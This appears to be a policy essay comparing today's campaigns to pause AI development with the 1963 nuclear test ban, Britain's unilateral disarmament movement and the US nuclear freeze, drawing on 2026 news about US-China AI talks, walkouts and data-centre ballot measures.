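The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" resemble the scientists who advised Eisenhower, except that they work for the AI companies. Eisenhower's advisers could contradict the weapons laboratories because they answered to him. An American president who wanted to know whether a pause would be safe and verifiable would need experts who don't depend on the AI companies for their jobs or their information.

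AI campaigners also lack a government that is willing to negotiate, which the test-ban movement had from 1958 onwards. Once Eisenhower had offered to stop testing, protesters could make it politically harder for him or his successor to withdraw the offer, and they could wait for the Soviet Union to change its position. Trump has made no such offer on AI. Until an American president does, campaigners are in roughly the same position as Stevenson in 1956, with a proposal that many people like but the government opposes.

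## What did rival powers and the builders stand to lose?

The 1963 treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain keep their weapons, factories and laboratories, and go on improving their bombs through underground tests. Governments that already had nuclear arsenals therefore gave up little by signing. France and China would have given up much more, and both refused to sign.

### What the signatories kept

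The three powers had just finished the heaviest round of testing in history when their negotiators met in Moscow. Between September 1961 and the end of 1962 they carried out nearly 250 tests, including about three dozen American explosions in the Pacific. By then their scientists had tested many of the designs saved up during the moratorium, so the powers gave up less by ending open-air tests than they would have two years earlier.

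The United States had about 28,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 4,000. The United States had also conducted roughly a hundred underground tests, compared with two by the Soviet Union. Kennedy's officials could therefore argue that the treaty would help preserve the American lead.

The main American loss was knowledge, because underground tests could not show how an explosion high in the air would affect radar and communications. The treaty also made it hard for the United States to catch up with the Soviet Union in very large bombs. The biggest Soviet test had been about 50 megatons and the biggest American one 15. Neither country ever exploded much more than about 5 megatons underground. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the United States could build a bomb of 50 to 60 megatons without further tests, though he saw little military use for one.

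Britain lost least. It had not tested in the atmosphere since 1958 and was already using the American site in Nevada for underground tests.

| State | Position in mid-1963 | What it would lose by signing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 28,000 weapons; long experience of underground tests | Tests of very large bombs and of the effects of explosions in the air | Signed |
| Soviet Union | Perhaps 4,000 weapons; a lead in very large bombs | The same tests, with little experience underground to replace them | Signed |
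| Britain | A few hundred weapons; use of the Nevada site | Very little | Signed |
| France | A tested fission bomb, but no hydrogen bomb | The easiest route to a hydrogen bomb | Refused |
| China | No bomb yet | The easiest way to test its first one | Refused |

### Why France and China refused

President Charles de Gaulle wanted a French nuclear force that did not depend on American decisions. France had already tested underground in the Sahara, but it planned to test its much more powerful hydrogen bomb in the open air and was preparing a site in the Pacific. Kennedy privately offered to discuss nuclear help that would have made those tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused. He argued in public that the treaty left the superpowers able to destroy the world and would not lead France to give up its own weapons.

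China's government called the treaty "a big fraud" on 31 July 1963 and proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. It said the three signatories wanted to keep their monopoly and tie the hands of everyone else. It also had a grievance against the Soviet Union, which had promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb, then withdrew the offer in June 1959, giving the test ban talks as one reason. The Chinese government made this public in August 1963.

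France and China had a point about the treaty's fairness, since the countries that had tested most gave up the least. The two governments were also acting in their own interest. A state that is behind can accept a halt, as the Soviet Union did, if what it already has is enough for its security, but France and China didn't think they had enough.

China is second in AI. Its position is better than it was in nuclear weapons in 1963, because Chinese companies already build advanced models. But a joint halt would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have to decide whether it could accept that.

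### What the builders got for their consent

The scientists who built American bombs resisted a test ban for years. In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, founders of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told Eisenhower that a few more years of tests could produce bombs with almost no fallout. This gave him a reason to keep testing that appealed even to people worried about fallout. In August 1963 Teller told senators that the test ban treaty would endanger the country, mainly because the United States needed open-air tests to learn how to defend itself against missiles.

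The laboratories' directors disagreed about the treaty. John Foster of Livermore opposed it, while Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, the older laboratory, supported it. The military chiefs were also reluctant. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it.

The Joint Chiefs supported ratification on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

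1. The United States would run a large and continuing programme of underground tests.
2. It would keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to attract and retain good scientists.
3. It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly.
4. It would get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The first two conditions guaranteed the laboratories work and money. The third was a response to 1961, when the Soviet Union was ready to test and the United States was not. Kennedy won the builders' consent by promising that the treaty would not shrink their programme, and he confirmed the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders in September, two weeks before the vote.

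The president could have gone ahead with the test ban without the laboratories' consent, but probably not without the Joint Chiefs', because senators listened to the chiefs. The government owned the bombs, the material inside them and the test sites. The University of California ran both laboratories under contract, but neither could explode a bomb without the president's approval. The Soviet and British programmes also belonged to their states, so although Teller could testify and appear on television, he could not take his tests elsewhere.

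### Who could order an AI company to stop?

Private companies own the leading American AI models and most of the means of making them. Company heads can stop their own training runs, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed, but a president cannot end the industry's work by ordering a government laboratory to stop. A general halt would probably need a new law.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the company heads with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She writes that Altman and Amodei are also individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledges that a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas the harm she fears from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. But she finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans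 are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it.

Gibbons is writing about decisions to launch weapons and release models. Concentrated power made it easier to stop nuclear testing, because Eisenhower could halt American tests by announcing it. The chief executive of an AI company has less freedom, because investors expect better models and customers can move to a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. A board or an executive who tried to halt development for long could expect similar resistance, although that dispute was not about a pause.

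The AI companies also have more to lose than the weapons laboratories did. Livermore and Los Alamos had one customer, which promised in the safeguards to keep paying them. A government could offer AI companies something similar by letting them sell their existing models, keep their chips and use their researchers on safety. This would be worth a good deal to them, because a model earns money for longer if no rival may surpass it, and nobody has to pay for its successor. But investors hope to gain more than that from AI that can do most human work.

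The people who build AI admit its dangers much more readily than Teller admitted those of testing. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wanted researchers to leave the "default path". None of these men has offered to stop alone for long, and Amodei's plan for a slower pace still depends on staying ahead of China.

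Governments have their own reasons to want better AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Like Teller, he holds that a country needs the next generation of a technology to protect itself from its rival's.

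Trump told a reporter after the November summit that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Kennedy did not have to weigh a comparable commercial loss when he signed the test ban treaty in 1963, because hydrogen bombs had no commercial market.

Trump is still willing to restrict the companies when he thinks it serves the national interest. On 20 November he said he would penalise those that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His government has also restricted chip sales and delayed the release of models. The American state could do far more to slow AI than it has, even without a new law from Congress.

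### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue about it, according to SCMP (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. The first exchange was in September, during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, described the exchange as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

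Xi came to Washington a few days later. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Neither government promised to slow down. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

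Bessent set out more practical aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China's government objected.

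The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They came away with different accounts of what they had agreed about AI:

- **China's written account.** Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account did not mention chips.
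- **Bessent's account.** He said on 20 November that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.
- **Trump's account.** He told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". He gave no details.

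VOA reports that the military pledge does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing. The new pledge covers far more military decisions.

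The closest nuclear counterpart to the incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban treaty. The hotline helped leaders manage a crisis but did not limit their weapons programmes. The treaty followed so soon only because diplomats had been negotiating it for five years, whereas American and Chinese officials have not begun to negotiate a limit on training runs.

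*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The article is from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but Trump and Bessent say much the same. That aim does not rule out an agreement, since Kennedy also wanted to keep his lead when he agreed to the test ban in 1963. The harder problem is that Trump expects the race to have a winner. He said "Whoever wins SI wins" the day after he returned from China, and a leader who believes that has little reason to stop while he is ahead.

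### Can a country have enough AI?

Critics of the comparison often argue that a bigger bomb adds little once a state can destroy its enemy's cities, but a more capable AI system is always worth having.

They are right about the size of bombs. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. Take the area destroyed by a one-megaton bomb as 1:

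- One bomb of 50 megatons destroys an area of 50^(2/3), or about 13.6.
- Fifty bombs of one megaton, spread out, destroy an area of 50.

Fifty smaller bombs do almost four times as much damage as a single bomb with the same total yield. The treaty therefore stopped the superpowers from testing very large bombs when they had little reason to want them. They were more interested in lighter warheads that would fit on missiles, and they could test those underground.

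McNamara's staff later calculated how large the whole arsenal needed to be. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked for him, published the figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs reached the Soviet Union, they would destroy 76% of its industry. With 800, the figure would rise only to 77%.

The American arsenal kept growing until 1967, when it held about 31,000 weapons, and the Soviet arsenal reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. The two superpowers could have been satisfied much earlier, but each was comparing its arsenal with the other's. They signed the test ban while both arsenals were growing, so the ban cannot have come about because they were satisfied with the number of weapons they had.

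The objection is stronger when it concerns benefits that don't depend on being ahead. A country gained little from better bombs if its rival got them too. Two countries that both get better AI may both gain new medicines and cheaper services. The worked example of two rivals can show what difference this makes. There, each side gets 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue. Let *g* be the benefit that each side gets from better AI, and *d* the damage that each expects from it:

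- If both continue, each gets 2 + *g* − *d*.
- A joint halt is better for both when 4 is greater than 2 + *g* − *d*, so when *g* − *d* is less than 2.

For nuclear tests, *g* was close to zero, so a halt that both sides kept was better for both. For AI, it could be large. If *g* is 5 and *d* is 1, both sides prefer to continue, even with perfect verification. If *d* is 4 instead, both prefer to stop. Whether a halt is in the rivals' interest therefore depends mostly on how dangerous they think the next models are.

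This is a greater obstacle than the lack of a level of AI capability that countries would consider enough. Rivals can agree to stop at an arbitrary level if both would rather stop than continue, just as a speed limit can work without there being a speed that satisfies drivers. But China, or any other country that is behind, would more readily accept a common limit if it believed that models below the limit were good enough.

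### American power and the spread of the bomb

Free Beacon, a conservative American publication, makes a different case against an AI treaty, arguing that American power did far more than treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states had recognised nuclear arsenals when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and four more have acquired the bomb. Most American allies refrained because they trusted the United States to defend them. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

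Free Beacon is right about the allies, but it counts too many failures against the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed it, and Israel had probably built its first bomb before 1970. Only North Korea joined, cheated and left. There are also only nine nuclear states, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared there would be by the 1970s.

American power and the treaty also reinforced each other. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under pressure from Washington, then dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) argues that the United States used its influence to get other states to accept non-proliferation agreements. A treaty gave American diplomats a specific commitment to ask for and inspectors a right to check that a government kept it.

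The argument fits the 1963 treaty even less well. The United States needed Soviet consent because it could not force the Soviet Union to stop testing, and it could not persuade France, an ally under its protection, to sign. It also considered using force against China. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe how Kennedy had Harriman sound out Khrushchev in Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its bomb the following year.

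American power in AI comes mostly from chips. Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the best that China can buy under licence, and he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. But Trump concedes that China will make its own chips if it can't buy American ones. Export controls may keep China behind for some years, but they don't slow the American companies that build the most capable models, so a government that feared superintelligence itself would need another policy.

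Free Beacon also objects that stopping American data centres would be unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. The objection is reasonable against a halt in one country, especially if better models are needed to find software flaws before attackers do. It is weaker against a halt that also binds China, because the attackers' models would stop improving too.

### An AI that nobody controls

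People who want a worldwide ban reply to both objections that no state would gain from building a superintelligence, because nobody would control it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls AI development "a race to suicide". On this view, leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty to save their own lives and would help to enforce it. In the worked example, *d* would be so large that no benefit could outweigh it.

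The reply is sound if its premise is true and leaders believe it. The website itself explains what happens if they don't. A leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Suppose he values success at *W* and counts the catastrophe as a loss of *L*:

- At a 5% risk, he goes ahead if 0.95*W* is greater than 0.05*L*. He stops only if he thinks the catastrophe is more than 19 times as bad as success is good.
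- At a 50% risk, he stops if he thinks it is any worse than success is good.
- At a 95% risk, he stops even if he thinks it is only a tenth as bad.

Most people would say that human extinction is far more than 19 times as bad as winning a technological race is good, so even a 5% risk of extinction should be enough to stop a leader from racing to build superintelligence. But a leader who expects his rival to build it anyway may think that he would face the danger even if he stopped, and that by racing he could at least hope to win. To stop, he would have to believe both that the risk is serious and that his rival would stop too.

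Leaders would also need to agree on where the danger begins. A government could accept that superintelligence would kill everyone and still think the next model is safe, profitable and useful to its army. If its rival thinks the danger begins at a different point, both could support a ban in principle while the most capable models keep improving.

Finally, the reply relies on force against any government that remains unconvinced. The website says that countries that had signed the ban might have to attack one that pressed ahead, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A coalition could threaten a small country this way. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both have nuclear weapons, so each would have to be persuaded.

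Neither has been so far. Xi says that AI must remain under human control, which is compatible with both a ban on superintelligence and a race to build a superintelligence that obeys people. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" and says that "we have to be careful".

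## Why did the larger demands, unilateral disarmament and the nuclear freeze, end differently?

The test ban required governments to give up one activity. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) and the American nuclear freeze campaign wanted much more, and neither got it. CND won over the Labour Party but lost its support after a year. The freeze campaign persuaded most Americans but not President Reagan, who nevertheless signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles.

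### Labour's year of unilateralism

From 1959 the Easter marchers reversed their route and walked from Aldermaston to London, so that they finished in front of a crowd. In 1960 between 60,000 and 100,000 people filled Trafalgar Square at the end of the march. CND ran no candidates and hoped instead to convert the Labour Party, which had just lost its third general election in a row.

In April 1960 the Conservative government unintentionally helped the campaign for unilateral disarmament by cancelling Blue Streak, the missile it had been developing to carry British warheads, and turning to an American one. Britain's independent deterrent now depended on another country, so Labour politicians and trade unionists found it easier to ask what it was for.

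Unions dominated Labour's annual conference because each union cast a single block vote for all its affiliated members. Frank Cousins (no relation to Norman Cousins) led the largest, the Transport and General Workers' Union, which had about a million votes. At the October 1960 conference, his union's motion against any defence policy based on nuclear weapons passed by about 43,000 votes out of 6.5 million. A motion from the engineers' union calling on Britain to renounce the weapons outright passed by about 400,000.

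The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to "fight and fight and fight again" to reverse the decision. Most Labour MPs agreed with him, and he held that the conference could not bind them. His supporters organised in the unions and local parties, and over the following spring and summer several large unions, including the engineers, changed sides. In October 1961 the conference backed Gaitskell's defence policy by more than two to one. The Soviet Union had resumed testing a month earlier, but the unions had already decided by then.

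CND was also divided. Its president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, resigned in the autumn of 1960 to lead illegal sit-down protests, which its chairman, Canon John Collins, opposed. Labour returned to power in 1964 under Harold Wilson and kept the American Polaris missiles that the Conservatives had ordered.

### Why a demand on one country lost

CND never had majority support. In polls around 1960, between about a fifth and a third of Britons wanted to give up the bomb whatever other countries did. Americans had given similar answers about stopping nuclear tests unilaterally.

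In the worked example of two rivals, a side that stops while the other continues gets the worst result, 0. CND's members argued that Britain wasn't one of the two rivals. They said its bombs added little to the American arsenal and made the country a target, so it could give them up at little risk and set an example. The first half of this argument was reasonable. But if Britain was safe because America protected it, its disarmament would change little in the world. And if Britain also expelled American bases and left NATO, as CND came to demand, it would lose that protection, a point Gaitskell pressed hard. Nobody could show that the Soviet Union would follow Britain's example, and once Britain had given up its weapons, it could no longer offer them in exchange for Soviet cuts.

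Labour tried again in 1983 with a manifesto that promised a non-nuclear defence policy, but won only 28% of the vote. The Falklands War and a split in the party probably hurt it more than its defence policy did. Labour lost again in 1987 with a similar policy, which it abandoned two years later.

South Africa disarmed unilaterally around 1990, dismantling its six bombs after its government concluded that they no longer made the country safer. No mass movement there had demanded it. A government can evidently disarm alone when it no longer sees a rival it needs the weapons for, but the United States and China each see the other as a rival in AI.

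A halt to AI development in the United States alone would still achieve more than British disarmament could have. Britain had only a small part of the world's nuclear weapons, while American companies build the most capable AI models. If those companies stopped, the best models would get no better until Chinese laboratories caught up, which on Trump's estimate would take at least a year. The case for a unilateral American halt therefore depends on what people could do with that year, and on whether China would use it to negotiate or to take the lead.

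### The freeze at the ballot box

Randall Forsberg's proposal avoided CND's main difficulty because it required the Soviet Union to stop too. Within months, Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, and other campaigners in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state Senate districts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried the same day, according to The Nation.

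Two years later, in 1982, ten states voted on the freeze, according to Cortright, a veteran of the campaign writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. An earlier article in The Nation about the 1987 missile treaty gives nine, which is the number that voted in November; Wisconsin had voted in September. Only Arizona rejected the freeze. More than 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour, but none of the results was binding.

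The freeze campaign's allies included retired admirals, labour unions, Hollywood celebrities and people who simply wanted a smaller defence budget. Henry Maar's history of the movement, *Freeze!*, calls the National Conference of Catholic Bishops its "moral backbone". In May 1983 the bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter that accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. An earlier draft had asked the superpowers to "curb" new weapons, the word the Reagan administration preferred, but the bishops changed it back to "halt".

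On 20 November 1983 an estimated 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear war and its aftermath in Kansas. A freeze activist ran much of its publicity without ABC's knowledge. In a Gallup poll that December, 24% of people named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times as many as in July. *The Nation* calls the film the likely cause of the rise. It may have been, but Soviet negotiators also walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, as new American missiles were arriving in Europe.

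Members of Congress could please voters by supporting a freeze in principle while paying for the weapons it would have prohibited. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, with the support of 60 Republicans. The resolution was not binding, and an amendment would have ended any freeze that did not soon lead to reductions. About three weeks later, the House approved money for the MX, a new American missile with ten warheads. The Senate set the freeze aside that October.

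In the 1984 presidential election, every major Democratic candidate endorsed the freeze, including the nominee, Walter Mondale, but Reagan won 49 states. Kehler later regretted the freeze campaign's alliance with politicians who had backed it mainly because they disliked Reagan.

The result looked like a verdict on the freeze, but simple arithmetic suggests that it wasn't. Polls had found at least 70% support for a bilateral freeze. Reagan got about 59% of the vote, and all his opponents together got about 41%. Suppose that voters in 1984 held the same views as the people polled:

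- Even if everyone who voted against Reagan supported the freeze, that makes only 41 of the 70 points.
- The other 29 points must have come from people who voted for Reagan.
- That is 29 out of 59, or about half of his voters.

Millions of Americans supported the nuclear freeze but still voted in 1984 for Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, because they cared more about other issues. The campaign to halt AI development could easily have the same problem.

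### Did it prepare the arms cuts?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20 missiles of this kind since the 1970s, and NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in response, while offering to negotiate. Millions of people in Western Europe marched against the missiles.

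The Nation's *Freeze AI!* argues that the freeze campaign was "far from a failure" because it pushed Reagan towards arms control and gave Gorbachev room to pursue it. The rival explanation is that NATO's missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain and Gorbachev, as the new Soviet leader, took the opportunity. The order of events partly supports both explanations.

| Date | Event | What it supports |
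|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | After huge marches in Europe, Reagan proposes the "zero option", no such missiles on either side | Influence of protest |
| November 1983 | The first American missiles arrive; the Soviet negotiators walk out | Neither: protest had not stopped the missiles, and the missiles had not produced a deal |
| January 1985 | The Soviet Union agrees to new talks, though the missiles are still there | Deployment |
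| March 1985 | Gorbachev comes to power | Change of Soviet leader |
| October 1986 | At Reykjavík, Gorbachev accepts most of the zero option | Change of Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | The two leaders sign the INF Treaty | All three |

Protesters have their strongest claim to have influenced the treaty at its beginning, when Reagan proposed the zero option. The Nation's article on the treaty, whose author took part in the movement, reports that a State Department official told the scholar and activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea from your banners." Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, also traced the zero option partly to antinuclear groups. Many American officials disliked the proposal but accepted it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The credit for it belongs to European marchers, since the American freeze campaign was still small when Reagan made the proposal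 in November 1981, seven months before the rally in New York.

From 1982, the White House's behaviour showed the freeze campaign's influence. In April that year Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters he was with them. In private, his communications director said many people regarded the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defence plans. Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote, "The fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret." These remarks are better evidence than most memoirs because Clark had no reason to flatter the protesters. Cortright adds that the change in tone came before Gorbachev took office, so he can't have caused it.

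Reagan also had his own reasons. After an advance screening of *The Day After*, he wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and within days he was wondering aloud about proposing to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. This went further than the freeze campaign's demands. At Reykjavík he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to begin eliminating them, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not give up his planned missile defence system.

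Critics of the freeze had serious strategic objections, beyond the columnist Charles Krauthammer's insult about "strategic vacuity." By 1983 the Soviet Union had about 350 SS-20s, each with three warheads, and NATO had nothing comparable on land. A freeze that year would have kept the SS-20s in place and barred NATO's answer to them. It would also have stopped both sides from replacing vulnerable missiles with ones that could survive a surprise attack, such as those on submarines. Supporters answered that each superpower already had thousands of other warheads, so a local advantage in Europe hardly mattered. They were probably right about the military balance, but the critics were right that a freeze would have given Moscow less reason to scrap the SS-20s.

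Deployment alone didn't produce the treaty either. The two Soviet leaders before Gorbachev faced the same American missiles and refused the same offer. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and he later made several large concessions without getting anything comparable in return, so he might have given up the SS-20s even without the deployment.

The INF missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads. Most of the later reductions, which eventually exceeded 80%, followed the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. By then the freeze campaign had merged with SANE and lost most of its public presence. Its clearest direct result was a smaller one, limits on the MX missile. According to Cortright, the campaign against the MX helped to cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50 and to cancel a plan to move them around the deserts of Utah and Nevada.

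On balance, protest helped to start talks and soften Reagan's position, but the treaty then depended on people the protesters had little influence over. This is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, but delay matters more in their case. In 1988 the superpowers could still destroy the missiles they had deployed in 1983. Campaigners who think superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept success five years late, because they believe nobody would be able to dismantle the superintelligence by then.

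### The people who copy it

Garrison Lovely's *Freeze AI!*, in The Nation, draws its main lesson from the freeze's simplicity. Kehler had said the campaign broke the hold of a "nuclear priesthood". Lovely thinks a similar priesthood dominates the AI debate and has mostly preferred technical proposals and private influence to mass politics. He concedes that the freeze had advantages, including a danger nobody could deny and an existing peace movement.

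The walkout that Irreplaceable organised for 20 October 2026 was the largest attempt so far to apply the lesson. Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24. Irreplaceable had told supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account omits the next five years, including the arrival of the missiles in Europe and the collapse of the Geneva talks. Irreplaceable also said that people "walked out in 1982", but the rally was on a Saturday.

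The walkout's demand was much less simple than Forsberg's. Organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in it, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections, as WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports. All three are vague enough to be hard to satisfy, and none involves another country. Local groups added their own concerns:

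- At Florida A&M University, students talked mainly about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants.
- In Colorado, speakers wanted a statewide moratorium and restrictions on data centres, and some worried about the climate and jobs for programmers (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*).
- In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts teachers' union called for "schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).
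- In San Francisco, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and asked Congress for more thoughtful regulation (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)).

A student who objects to chatbots in classrooms and a researcher who fears extinction can march together, but they may split once a government offers one of them what they want. Although supporters of the nuclear freeze also had different motives, they had all endorsed the same short proposal.

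On 30 November Semafor reported on a new campaign to freeze AI development that is modeled on the nuclear freeze. In National Review the next day, Rothman called the people behind it the most dogmatic opponents of AI. That description fits some AI campaigners but not the nuclear freeze movement. Forsberg's proposal left existing arsenals alone, and this moderation was a large part of its appeal. If AI campaigners want to copy what worked, they should ask both the United States and China to halt development, while letting companies keep their existing models.

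### The March 2026 coalition

In March 2026 an unusually broad group issued a joint declaration on AI, which the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists among the signatories the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and several religious organisations. The group is probably as politically broad as the freeze coalition was.

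The declaration contains 34 principles. TAG24 singles out three measures: a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. A company could comply with all three and still train a larger model. A long list makes it easier for people who disagree with each other to sign, but it doesn't give voters a single proposal to support, as the freeze did when it was put on ballots.

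Religious support is also weaker so far. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed, but both have far less reach than the Catholic bishops, who could speak to about 50 million Americans through their parishes. The Institute relies more on money, and launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states that month.

### What voters decided about data centres

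The closest parallel to the freeze referendums came on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Published totals conflict, but in the most detailed tally, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of the 41.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
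| Full bans on data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Measures to rezone land or let projects go forward | 6 | Defeated |
| Stricter reviews of large developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

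National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same total and says all 41 counts are complete. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) gives a lower figure, "at least 33", which came from a tracker's unfinished count just after election day. Its headline is wrong, since no state voted as a whole and most of the measures were not full bans.

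FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions. This figure seems to come from the same tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which keeps its own list of measures. The tracker counts a "no" on a pro-data-centre question as a vote for restriction, so the 44 probably include defeated proposals as well as approved restrictions.

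Even the one exception, in Harwood, was not really a vote for data centres. Voters rejected the new review process by 325 to 105, but that process would not have applied to the data centre that a Texas company is already building there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor denied the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

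Counting earlier votes, the restrictive side had won 46 of 47 measures by mid-November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The industry then won in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December, when voters passed two measures allowing the town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That brought the restrictive side's record to 46 of 49. Hollis in Maine and Mandan in North Dakota were due to vote later in December.

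### AI or the electricity bill?

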